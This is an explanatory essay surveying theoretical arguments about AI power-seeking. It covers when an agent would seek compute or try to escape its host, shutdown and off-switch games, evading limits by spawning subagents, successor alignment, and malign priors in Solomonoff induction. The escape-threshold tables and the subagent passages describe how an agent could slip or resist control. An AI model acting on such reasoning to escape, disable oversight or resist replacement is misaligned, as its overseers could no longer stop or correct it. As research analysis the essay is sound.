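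To see how interiority works, suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of up to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the other two. More compute would let it raise any outcome to 80 percent and reduce the others to 10 percent each. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its best expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.85. The same is true of any preferences, with a different size of increase, unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes. Such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get the extra compute.

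The proof assumes that the agent's new position is better in every direction, with a range of outcomes that contains the old one. Tarsney calls the connection between extra compute and such a position "a bit more tenuous". Suppose one of the three outcomes is that the owner's budget remains unspent. Buying compute would make that outcome harder to reach, so the new range would no longer contain the old one, and an agent that cared mostly about the budget would refuse. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices, if not all, close off some possibilities, so real options will rarely if ever meet the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2 exactly. The propositions may still be a useful approximation when getting compute has small side effects.

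Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness true but uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is anything else that comes free. Tarsney accepts that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but denies that they are empty, because they imply that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Tarsney's definition also does not depend on what the agent wants, unlike the one Gallow criticised.

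Tarsney also proved a limit on all such results. No ranking of every possible position by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 25 percent probability, leaving the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, so neither option gives more power for both agents.

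The gap matters less when an agent could gain almost complete control, because being able to bring about any outcome with near certainty would put it in an excellent position whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining that control, and less predictive for agents with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

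### How strong is the effect when desires are random?

Gallow accepted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires might be a random sample of all possible desires. Even then, whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. This counts against Altair's use of the word "will" if the word covers every possible goal, but not against a claim about most goals.

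Under Gallow's assumptions, random desires are equally likely to favour either action in a single choice between two. In more complicated cases, Gallow found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later. But there was no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving or improving one's own intelligence.

The bias towards certainty can conflict with the bias towards later choices. In the example with four final states, the agent knows exactly where each path leads. Suppose instead that A remains certain but the junction offers three gambles, each with an even chance of leading to either of two states that no other option can reach. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the share of random goals that favour the junction falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. If each gamble covers 100 equally likely states, the share falls to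 about 53 percent. A gamble's expected reward is an average, so the more states the gamble covers, the less likely that average is to be extremely high.

Getting more compute often means accepting uncertainty of this kind, since the agent may not succeed and may not know what the hardware will let it do. Asked which bias would be stronger in one example, Gallow replied, "I've no idea". The answer depends on the decision, so Gallow's results don't establish how often a random agent would seek compute. Tarsney points out that the exact figure may matter little for safety, because even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

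### From possible goals to trained systems

The share of possible goals that favour an action can differ from the probability that a developer will build an agent with one of those goals. If a company trains its systems to prefer state A and succeeds 99 times in 100, only one system in 100 will head for the junction, even though three-quarters of the ways of reassigning a system's rewards would favour going there.

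Thorstad calls this problem "motivational inertness" and illustrates it with someone who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of possible preferences that rank a crime highest, but it does not make a decent person noticeably more likely to commit one, because upbringing doesn't distribute values at random. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that some assignments of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though they added that this may be hard to do.

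Turner later extended the theory beyond optimal policies to "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be directed towards different ends by changing a parameter. Many useful training methods are retargetable. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that as the power at stake increases, a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking. This addresses the objection that no real system is optimal. But developers choose the settings, and the theorem still counts possible settings without establishing how likely each one is.

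Developers could also choose badly. Thorstad accepts that trained systems often learn somewhat different goals from those intended. For example, one program trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad doubts that such errors would be so extreme in systems that understand language well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

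Turner had already replied to this kind of argument in the dissertation, writing that an AI may well know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it can recognise a terrible plan. Researchers can find out whether a model also avoids such plans by directly observing its behaviour while it works on a task.

Thorstad's main target is a stronger claim than Altair's, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show this. A person can want a salary without robbing banks, let alone trying to rule the world. Altair's first claim requires only that an agent try to get more resources, so an agent that asked its operators for a second processor would count. But the difference between possible goals and trained ones matters even for this weaker claim. Tarsney, who defends a limited form of convergence,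 does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and allows that training might make those systems reliably averse to seeking power.

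## When would an agent try to free itself from its host?

An agent that wants more processors doesn't have to leave its host to get them, because it can ask and the host may agree. It may also have a reason to leave even when it has all the compute it can use, for example if its operators are about to change its goal. Altair's second claim, that an agent may try to free itself from the parent computation, is therefore about a separate decision from whether to seek more compute, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

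### What the host controls

Suppose a company runs an agent whose goal is to design a better battery by the end of the year. The host has five powers over the agent, and each can affect that goal:

- It sets the agent's budget. With half the processor time, the agent can test only about half as many designs.
- It can pause the agent. A pause would matter little without a deadline, but a six-month pause would use up half the year.
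- It can reset the agent to an earlier copy. This erases what the agent has learned since then, so it may repeat tests that have already failed.
- It can rewrite the agent. If the operators give it the goal of selling advertisements, the program keeps running but stops working on batteries.
- It can end the agent, which then does no more work of any kind.

Omohundro listed being rewritten among the things a capable agent would resist, because a version with a different goal would no longer serve its present one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends this to people's ability to override an agent, which it treats as a hindrance to almost any goal the agent regards as settled.

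How much the agent stands to lose depends on how likely the host is to use its powers and on what would happen next. Suppose the company ended the battery program but would start another tomorrow with the same notes. The agent would lose very little if its goal is for somebody to design the battery, but if its goal is to design the battery itself, it could no longer achieve it.

### When is leaving worth the risk?

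An attempt to leave may fail. Let p be the agent's estimate of its chance of getting away. V(out) is the value it places on getting away, V(caught) the value of trying and failing, and V(stay) the value of remaining where it is. The agent gains by trying when

p × V(out) + (1 − p) × V(caught) > V(stay)

Solving for p gives the chance of success that the agent needs:

p > (V(stay) − V(caught)) / (V(out) − V(caught))

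Suppose the agent values freeing itself at 0.9, a failed attempt at 0.1 and staying at 0.6. It will then try only if its chance of success is above 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. With an even chance, trying is worth 0.5, so it stays.

Shulman (2010) made an early version of this comparison in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, weighing an AI's expected utility from cooperating with people against its expected utility from attacking them, which could succeed or fail. An AI that might win but can't be confident of it is less dangerous because it is less likely to succeed and so has less motive to try.

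Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, breaks the decision down further in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants money that she would have to spend on the run under another name, and how much she fears prison. It also depends on how much she dislikes lying and stealing, which counts against the plan even if it works.

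The same considerations change an agent's threshold. Each row below the first changes one feature of the original example:

| Situation | V(out) | V(caught) | V(stay) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 62.5% |
| The host gives the agent more of what it wants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| The goal gains little from freedom | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 91% |
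| The agent counts breaking rules as a loss of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 75% |
| The host lets failed attempts off lightly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% |
| The host is about to end the agent anyway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Any chance at all |

A goal with a definite end often belongs in the third row, because an agent that can finish its work with the compute it has gains almost nothing from freeing itself. A deadline can have the same effect. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where more compute would help in principle but the agent has no time to obtain and use it.

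The last row matters for how a host treats agents it suspects. Severe consequences for a failed attempt lower V(caught) and so discourage attempts. But if the host also deletes agents that have made no attempt, staying becomes as bad as failing, so an agent loses nothing by trying.

### How intelligent is "sufficiently intelligent"?

When applied to an agent leaving its host, Altair's phrase from *Computation Hazards* can't mean one fixed level of intelligence. Greater ability usually raises p, but how high p must be before the agent tries to leave depends on its goal and its host. Two equally capable agents may therefore behave differently because one company treats or guards its agent better. If staying is worth at least as much to the agent as getting away, no amount of intelligence is sufficient to make it try.

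Ability also changes the value of leaving and the value of staying. A more capable agent could do more with its freedom, but it might also do more for its goal inside the host. The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An overconfident agent might try to leave long before it had a good chance of succeeding, and the attempt would warn its operators.

Carlsmith lists conditions that must hold before an agent makes this calculation. It has to form plans, act on them consistently, and consider leaving its host. An agent that arose by chance inside a search might not know there was anything outside the search to escape to.

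The calculation is simpler for an agent that can succeed very easily and in many different ways. Failure is so unlikely that it hardly matters. Inhibitions matter less too, since an agent that won't lie can probably find a way out that doesn't involve lying. The agent then only has to compare V(out) with V(stay), and a tiny difference is enough. If V(out) is 0.61, V(stay) is 0.6, and the value of failure is 0.1, an agent with a 99 percent chance of success should try to leave. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic argument for expecting AI takeover assumes an agent this powerful, and that people should try to avoid building one when nothing else would hold it back.

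A host can change both the agent's options and its motives. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which relies on locks and police but also on teaching children that stealing is wrong.

### Can a host make staying attractive?

Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by force. The law professor Peter Salib has developed a legal version of this idea. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, he proposed letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue when others wrongly interfere with them. These rights would give an AI something to lose, and so more reason to avoid conflict.

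Salib was considering systems whose goals partly overlap with human ones. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expected almost no overlap and doubted that people could commit in advance to sharing what they had. An agent in that situation would value its best peaceful option at close to zero. If it valued escaping at 0.9, failing at 0 and staying at 0.05, it would prefer to attempt escape whenever its chance of success was above about one in eighteen.

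The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent could rely on a promise. Even an agent that cares only about paperclips can use wages to buy wire, so a deal doesn't strictly require shared values. But a host that can later reset or rewrite the agent can also take the wages back, and an agent that can plan will consider that when it judges how much staying is worth.

### The off-switch game

This section has so far assumed that the agent knows what it wants. An agent may have a reason to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what its goal requires and believes that a person knows better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case as a game between a robot and a human.

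The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know the utility, U, of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Its choices are worth:

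Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 6. The second is the expected harm it would risk by acting at once, here 4. The advantage, Δ, is the smaller of the two, 4, which matches the difference between 6 and 2. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The same reasoning explains why free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

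Whether the robot should wait depends on how the switch is connected to U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, would switch the robot off 40 percent of the time, whether or not the action was good. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot should act at once. It therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning, but not from a well-informed human.

### When does the robot stop deferring?

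The result applies to a robot that works for the human. The battery agent has its own goal, and it would learn nothing about battery design from its operators' decision to end it. Gans objected on these grounds that the game leaves out the conflict of interest that makes control difficult. For agents more generally, *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some conditions that seem harmless will often try either to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or to make them press it, even when they have to give something up to do so.

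Even a robot with no goals of its own may stop deferring if the human makes mistakes. In the numerical example, suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 40 percent. If the robot is instead 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if the human errs less than 5 percent of the time. In both cases, waiting is better only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be by acting at once.

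A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting for the human, so any chance of human error is enough to make it act without waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

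A designer might respond by making the robot very uncertain. But a robot that is much less certain than the evidence warrants makes worse decisions, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If another source exists, the robot may prefer to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. In the original example, waiting for a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5, while consulting a perfectly reliable source would be worth 6.

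The human may also be rational but know less than the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

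| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for the user's approval, a user with version 1.0 says no, because running the code would be worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 says yes, because it would be worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, with the user's answers unchanged. The best policy for a perfectly cooperative assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time.

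If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often. They also assumed that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example with +10 and −10, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 4 units would make the robot act at once.

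In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) adds two doubts about the robot's reasoning. An agent might not value learning, and one that did might still not be certain to learn people's actual preferences from their behavior. The off-switch game does establish that goal-seeking alone doesn't give an agent an incentive to escape. Whether it has one depends on what it is trying to achieve and whom it has reason to trust.

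### Meeting a limit by creating another agent

Operators could also write limits into the goal itself, for example by asking an agent to solve a problem with at most a billion processor cycles and then shut down. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explained how an agent could obey such an instruction and still defeat its purpose. The agent could use a few of its cycles to create a second agent, or subagent, with the same goal but no limit. The original would then shut down as instructed, within its limit, while the subagent kept running.

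Limits on energy have the same weakness. So does an instruction to settle for a good enough result, since an agent could get one by building another agent that pursues the best possible result. An agent that must remain in a closed environment could stay there while arranging for a copy of itself to run outside it.

Whether this works depends on where the limit is. If Linux sets the limit on a group of processes, a subagent on the same machine gets no extra resources, because it shares its parent's allowance. The difficulty arises when the limit exists only in the agent's goal, or when the subagent can run on hardware that the host doesn't control. Sending out a subagent is then another way of leaving, with its own chance of success, and the original agent can stay where it is.

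The obvious remedy, forbidding subagents, is difficult because the term is hard to define. Armstrong asked whether it covers a corporation, a persuaded employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. The best definition he had found was an intelligence that plans and reacts to events. Such an intelligence might reveal itself by diverting a meteor that would otherwise hit Earth. But an agent that knew the definition could build a subagent that didn't react in the specified way.

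Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, tried to measure how much information a suspected subagent uses. In the example, an agent wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The agent can program a robot to choose a door before it goes to sleep, but the right door will be announced only after the agent is asleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that listens and understands succeeds every time. The gap measures how much the robot decides for itself. A guard at the doors complicates the measure, because a heavily armed robot could get past without any thought, while an unarmed one would have to negotiate. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without a further idea.

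Other rules create new loopholes. If the agent must have little influence on the world after it stops, it has reason to build powerful subagents that would carefully undo its earlier influence if anyone destroyed the agent. Armstrong considered alternatives such as restricting the agent to a fixed set of outputs, or making its subagents share its values so that a single instruction to stop would apply to them all. A commenter, Alex Mennen, thought it would be much easier to design controls that give an agent no reason to create subagents than to prevent a superintelligence from creating them, and Armstrong agreed.

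### Would an agent trust its own successor?

The subagent problem assumes that an agent can reliably pass on its goal. A reader of *The subagent problem is really hard* questioned this, pointing out that people who build AI are trying to make subagents and finding it very hard. If an agent has the same trouble, it might choose not to build a more capable successor, or even not to copy itself.

The paperclip maker that Gans described would not build a separate AI to gain power, since it would lose control of that AI. It could still build research assistants, because it could withhold resources from them.

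Gans considered whether the paperclip maker could tell the new AI to hand over what it collects. The new AI would then have to stop once it had collected enough. If it saw any chance that the paperclip maker would need it again, it would have a reason to keep running and keep resources for itself. Gans left open whether a single AI could avoid the problem by improving itself and binding its later self to its original goal.

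In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) made the argument without Gans's assumption that an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs. Suppose an AI gets credit for each paperclip it makes and copies that rule into a more capable successor. The successor gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the two compete for steel and the original loses.

Sharing a single score would not be enough to align the original agent and its successor either. Training may have taught the original to value something that only accompanied a high score, such as bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. A smarter successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but the original would regard it as a failure. To prevent this, the original would have to find its own learned goal among billions of weights and transfer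 it, which is close to a problem that human researchers have not solved.

A rule similar to the one for leaving applies to building a successor. Suppose a successor that shares the agent's goal is worth 0.9, one that doesn't is worth 0.1, and having no successor is worth 0.6. The agent should then build a successor only if the chance that it shares the goal is above 62.5 percent.

According to Salib, whether an agent would see the danger in time depends on the order in which it learns to improve itself, recognise the risk, and make a successor share its goals. It would improve itself without pause only if it could make successors share its goals before it could recognise the risk. Salib thinks this is unlikely because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody yet knows how to give those systems reliable goals. Salib therefore predicted that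 progress would level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AIs had any say in it. The prediction is about what the systems would choose for themselves, so continued progress under human direction wouldn't refute it.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposing view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. Salib agrees that it helps but weighs this against the risk of losing the goal. That argument is weaker for changes that carry much less of this risk, such as making an exact copy. If an agent's goal is for paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, the copy would help it rather than compete with it. Salib replies that training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so its goals are likely to refer to itself, and that large groups of copies may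 behave in ways none of them intended.

Faster hardware is another low-risk improvement. Salib argues that an agent might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice, and that running at a very different speed could change the agent's priorities. But an agent can also use existing machines. This seriously limits Altair's claims, because an agent could acquire more compute or move to another host without redesigning itself.

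Several readers suggested that an agent could modify itself gradually instead of creating a separate successor. The author, posting as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, replied that the modified agent might still end up with different goals and would then want to keep them. An agent might be able to detect the change in its goals just before it happened and stop, but probably only if it could already read its own goals.

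Caution about successors doesn't protect people for long if the agent eventually learns to build successors that share its goals, since those goals may not match human ones. It also doesn't stop people from building a better model. Salib notes that companies tend to stop running obsolete systems, which would give an AI a motive to obstruct the companies' research. The prospect of replacement also makes staying less valuable to the agent. If it lowers V(stay) from 0.6 to 0.2 in the original example, the agent needs a 12.5 percent chance of success before trying to leave, down from 62.5 percent.

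## Could such an agent arise in a computation that nobody built to contain one?

Whether an agent would appear unplanned in a large computation, as Altair feared, depends on how many programs the computation runs, how rare agents are among them, and whether anything steers the search towards agents.

### Running every program

Altair's clearest example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, the total weight behind a string of data x is

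M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 20 bits long and prints a 0 next, and the other is 23 bits long and prints a 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9, or 89 percent.

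The method can learn any pattern that a program can produce. If an n-bit program generates the data, that program always contributes at least 2^(−n) to M, so the total surprise over all predictions never exceeds n bits. An outcome that was given probability 1/2 counts as one bit of surprise, 1/4 as two bits, and so on.

Altair pointed out that a computation that runs every program also runs every dangerous one. No real machine can run every program, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general test can identify them all. A real machine has to limit both the length of the programs and the number of steps it runs.

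A commenter on Altair's essay, evand, objected that brute force would never get far enough to matter, and the arithmetic supports this. There are 2^(n+1) − 2 programs of between 1 and n bits. Suppose a machine has 10^30 operations to spend, which would take a computer that performs 10^18 a second about 32,000 years. If it runs each program for a million steps, then

(2^(n+1) − 2) × 10^6 ≤ 10^30, so n ≤ 78

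That is less than ten characters of ordinary text, and each further bit doubles the work. evand doubted that even a galaxy's worth of computers could reach 10^1000 operations. Even that many would cover only programs of up to about 3,300 bits, or some 410 characters.

evand added that a short program probably needs a very long time to do anything elaborate, so a search that cuts off slow programs would lose the most worrying ones. Altair agreed that running most programs was unrealistic and mainly of philosophical interest.

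Altair also considered computations that run a huge random sample of programs instead of every program of a given length. With the same 10^30 operations, a machine could run 10^24 random programs for a million steps each. It would probably come across any kind of program that makes up more than about one in 10^24 of the total, regardless of length.

### Programs that copy themselves without a goal

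Researchers have measured this kind of rarity for something simpler than an agent, a program that copies itself. The best-known early example is Tierra, a virtual computer that Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray started it with a self-copying program he had written by hand, and its descendants mutated. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs competed for processor time and memory, and evolved symbiosis and parasitism. None of them had a goal, but those that copied themselves well became common and the rest died out.

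Ray supplied the first replicator, so his work left open whether one would appear by chance. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested this with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a minimal programming language. Their computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing scored them. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

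Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. They almost never happened within the first 128 rounds, which suggested that few soups contained a working replicator from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another.

Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. It runs a program through five rounds of copying onto random neighbours, in several trials, and checks how many of its bytes survive. This let them compare the soup with simply generating programs at random:

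| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs in the soup rewrite one another | 5 million |
| Every byte is equally likely | 29 million |
| Bytes follow the frequencies that the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Half the bytes are working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

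Random generation was better than the soup at producing replicators once the mix of bytes was right. Replicators still had to interact with other programs to spread, since a program running alone has nowhere to copy itself.

These figures show why counting programs by length can mislead. Each program is 512 bits long, far beyond the 78-bit limit, yet one in 29 million uniformly random programs is a replicator. That is about the chance of guessing 25 bits correctly, because most of the bytes can be anything. The odds also depend heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with only one instruction, in which their shortest handwritten replicator took 25 bytes. No replicator appeared by chance in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the odds would be one in 2^200, or about one in 10^60.

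The replicators show that programs can take over the computing resources around them without having that as a goal. They are not agents, because they make no predictions, and they never got beyond the resources they started with. In one experiment, 16-byte programs ran in pairs on a simulated Z80 processor. More efficient replicators that used the processor's block-copying instructions replaced simpler ones, but no program could write outside its pair, because any memory address beyond the pair's 32 bytes wrapped round to the beginning.

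An agent would have to be far more complex than a copying loop, so we can't use the replicator figures to estimate how rare agents are. But copying with occasional errors is enough to start evolution, and on Earth evolution eventually produced people. So a long enough simulation of a simple universe might contain agents, even if its program is very short.

### Agents inside a universal predictor

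In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this possibility could make Solomonoff induction dangerous to use, even in an imaginary world with unlimited computing power. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. ("Prior" refers to the weights that the method gives programs before it sees any data.)

Suppose someone uses the method to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person, and another simulates the whole universe and reads off the typing. The second may be shorter, because the laws of physics may be simpler to describe than one person, and the method ignores how much longer it takes to run. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the person types.

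To estimate how short that third program could be, Xu considered Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Hobbyists have written it in as few as six bytes. Xu guessed that a starting pattern capable of producing intelligent life would add about eight bytes, and a rule for reading the output about two. Allowing for error, Xu put the total at 10 to 1,000 bytes. The low end, 80 bits, is just over the 78-bit limit, but the running time rules it out in practice, because a million steps would not be enough to update a billion active cells even once.

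With unlimited time, the inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple and realise that their universe is one of the programs Solomonoff induction runs. They could then try to influence anyone who uses the method. They would work out how users were most likely to read their universe's output, broadcast accurate predictions there until their program had gained enough weight in the induction, and send a false one when somebody was about to make an important decision. The false prediction might, for instance, lead users to write and run a program that served the inhabitants' aims.

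The limit on total surprise wouldn't prevent this. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit allows 1,000 bits of surprise in all. A false prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand uses up only about 10 of those bits.

The plan works only if the agents' program has at least comparable weight to the honest one. The honest program must describe our universe and then pick out one keyboard from every place in it where data could come from, including the insides of stars. The agents can ignore most of those places because they care only about people who use the method for important decisions. Xu guessed that they could neglect all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Together, these exclusions would save them roughly 30 to 40 bits.

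Such guesses are too imprecise to show which program would win. Xu's range for the size of the agents' universe spans almost 8,000 bits, and a difference of only ten bits changes the programs' relative weight about a thousandfold.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the agents are an unnecessary step. To decide what to broadcast, the agents must sample from some distribution over important worlds. A program could sample from the same distribution without simulating the agents, and Cohen and Hutter expect it to be shorter than one that simulates them.

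Xu uses an analogy to suggest why an indirect specification might be shorter than a direct one. In an invented version of the programming language Python where programmers must type every character ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program is to call ordinary Python and write the rest there. Similarly, it might take fewer bits to specify a simple universe whose inhabitants work out what is important than to define importance directly. The argument depends heavily on which specification takes fewer bits, and neither side has calculated this.

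The agents would also have trouble learning how they affected the program's output. In the standard mathematical model, a program writes its output to a tape that it cannot read back. Nothing inside the simulated universe depends on the tape, so the agents would have to guess which of their actions it records.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a further difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Agents inside a program could influence Solomonoff induction, but no program can carry it out, so they couldn't simulate its users to predict them. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but a practical method would favour fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe before making a prediction is extremely slow, so the agents inside it couldn't influence that method.

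A reply under the post compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that a rough approximation may not be good enough for the agents, because they are reasoning about a calculation that includes them, and a small error could change the result completely.

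Cole Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument but came to take it more seriously, as *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains. Solomonoff induction does not start out expecting to run on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its users know that it does, and the agents might be able to exploit this difference. But Wyeth also listed many conditions that the other universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for a vast number of simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

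### Would penalising slow programs help?

If the trouble comes from programs that simulate whole universes, one remedy is to give slow programs less weight, for example by dividing each program's weight by the number of steps it takes. A program that takes 10^40 times as many steps as another would then have to be about 133 bits shorter to have the same weight.

A rule of this kind is called a speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved that its version can predict data from a broad class of processes whose probabilities are feasible to estimate. A computer can calculate this prior, unlike Solomonoff's, but the paper guarantees only that the calculation takes at most doubly exponential time. A limit of 2^(2^n) already exceeds 10^300 when n is 10, so the speed prior is still mainly a theoretical tool.

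The penalty might also fail. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which aliens build "zoos", real planets that resemble Earth, and control what their inhabitants observe. A program could reason abstractly that the observer probably lives in a zoo, without simulating the aliens atom by atom, and such a program might be both short and fast. A commenter questioned whether this would work, since the program would apparently still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would make the observer see.

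An outright time limit, by contrast, would exclude any program that simulates our universe in full, as a commenter on Wyeth's post noted. The best remaining program might be another general method of prediction, with its own weights and possibly its own goals.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered a related remedy, which is to choose the smallest circuit that solves a set of tasks. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, so this limits both the size of the solution and how much computation it performs. Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive, because it might save space by learning as it runs, and what it learned might be a deceptive agent. His argument doesn't settle whether the preference for small circuits could cause deception without such learning.

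Most of this theory does not cover neural networks, because training adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure and size the developers have already chosen, rather than comparing programs of different lengths and speeds. Christiano thought that networks probably pose no such danger if every step of their computation has its own weights, because each additional step would have to be learned separately. Large language models, however, reuse the same weights for every piece of text they read.

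### Searches that select

evand's estimate assumes that a search learns nothing from its failures. Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of 100 bits. If it learns only whether each guess is right, it needs about 6 × 10^29 guesses on average. If it also learns how many bits are correct, it can flip one bit at a time and keep the improvements, so it needs only about 100.

Evolutionary programs and gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, both build on partial success. Gradient descent measures a network's error on some examples, works out how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. Brute force could never find a good network of that size, but developers routinely use gradient descent to train much larger ones.

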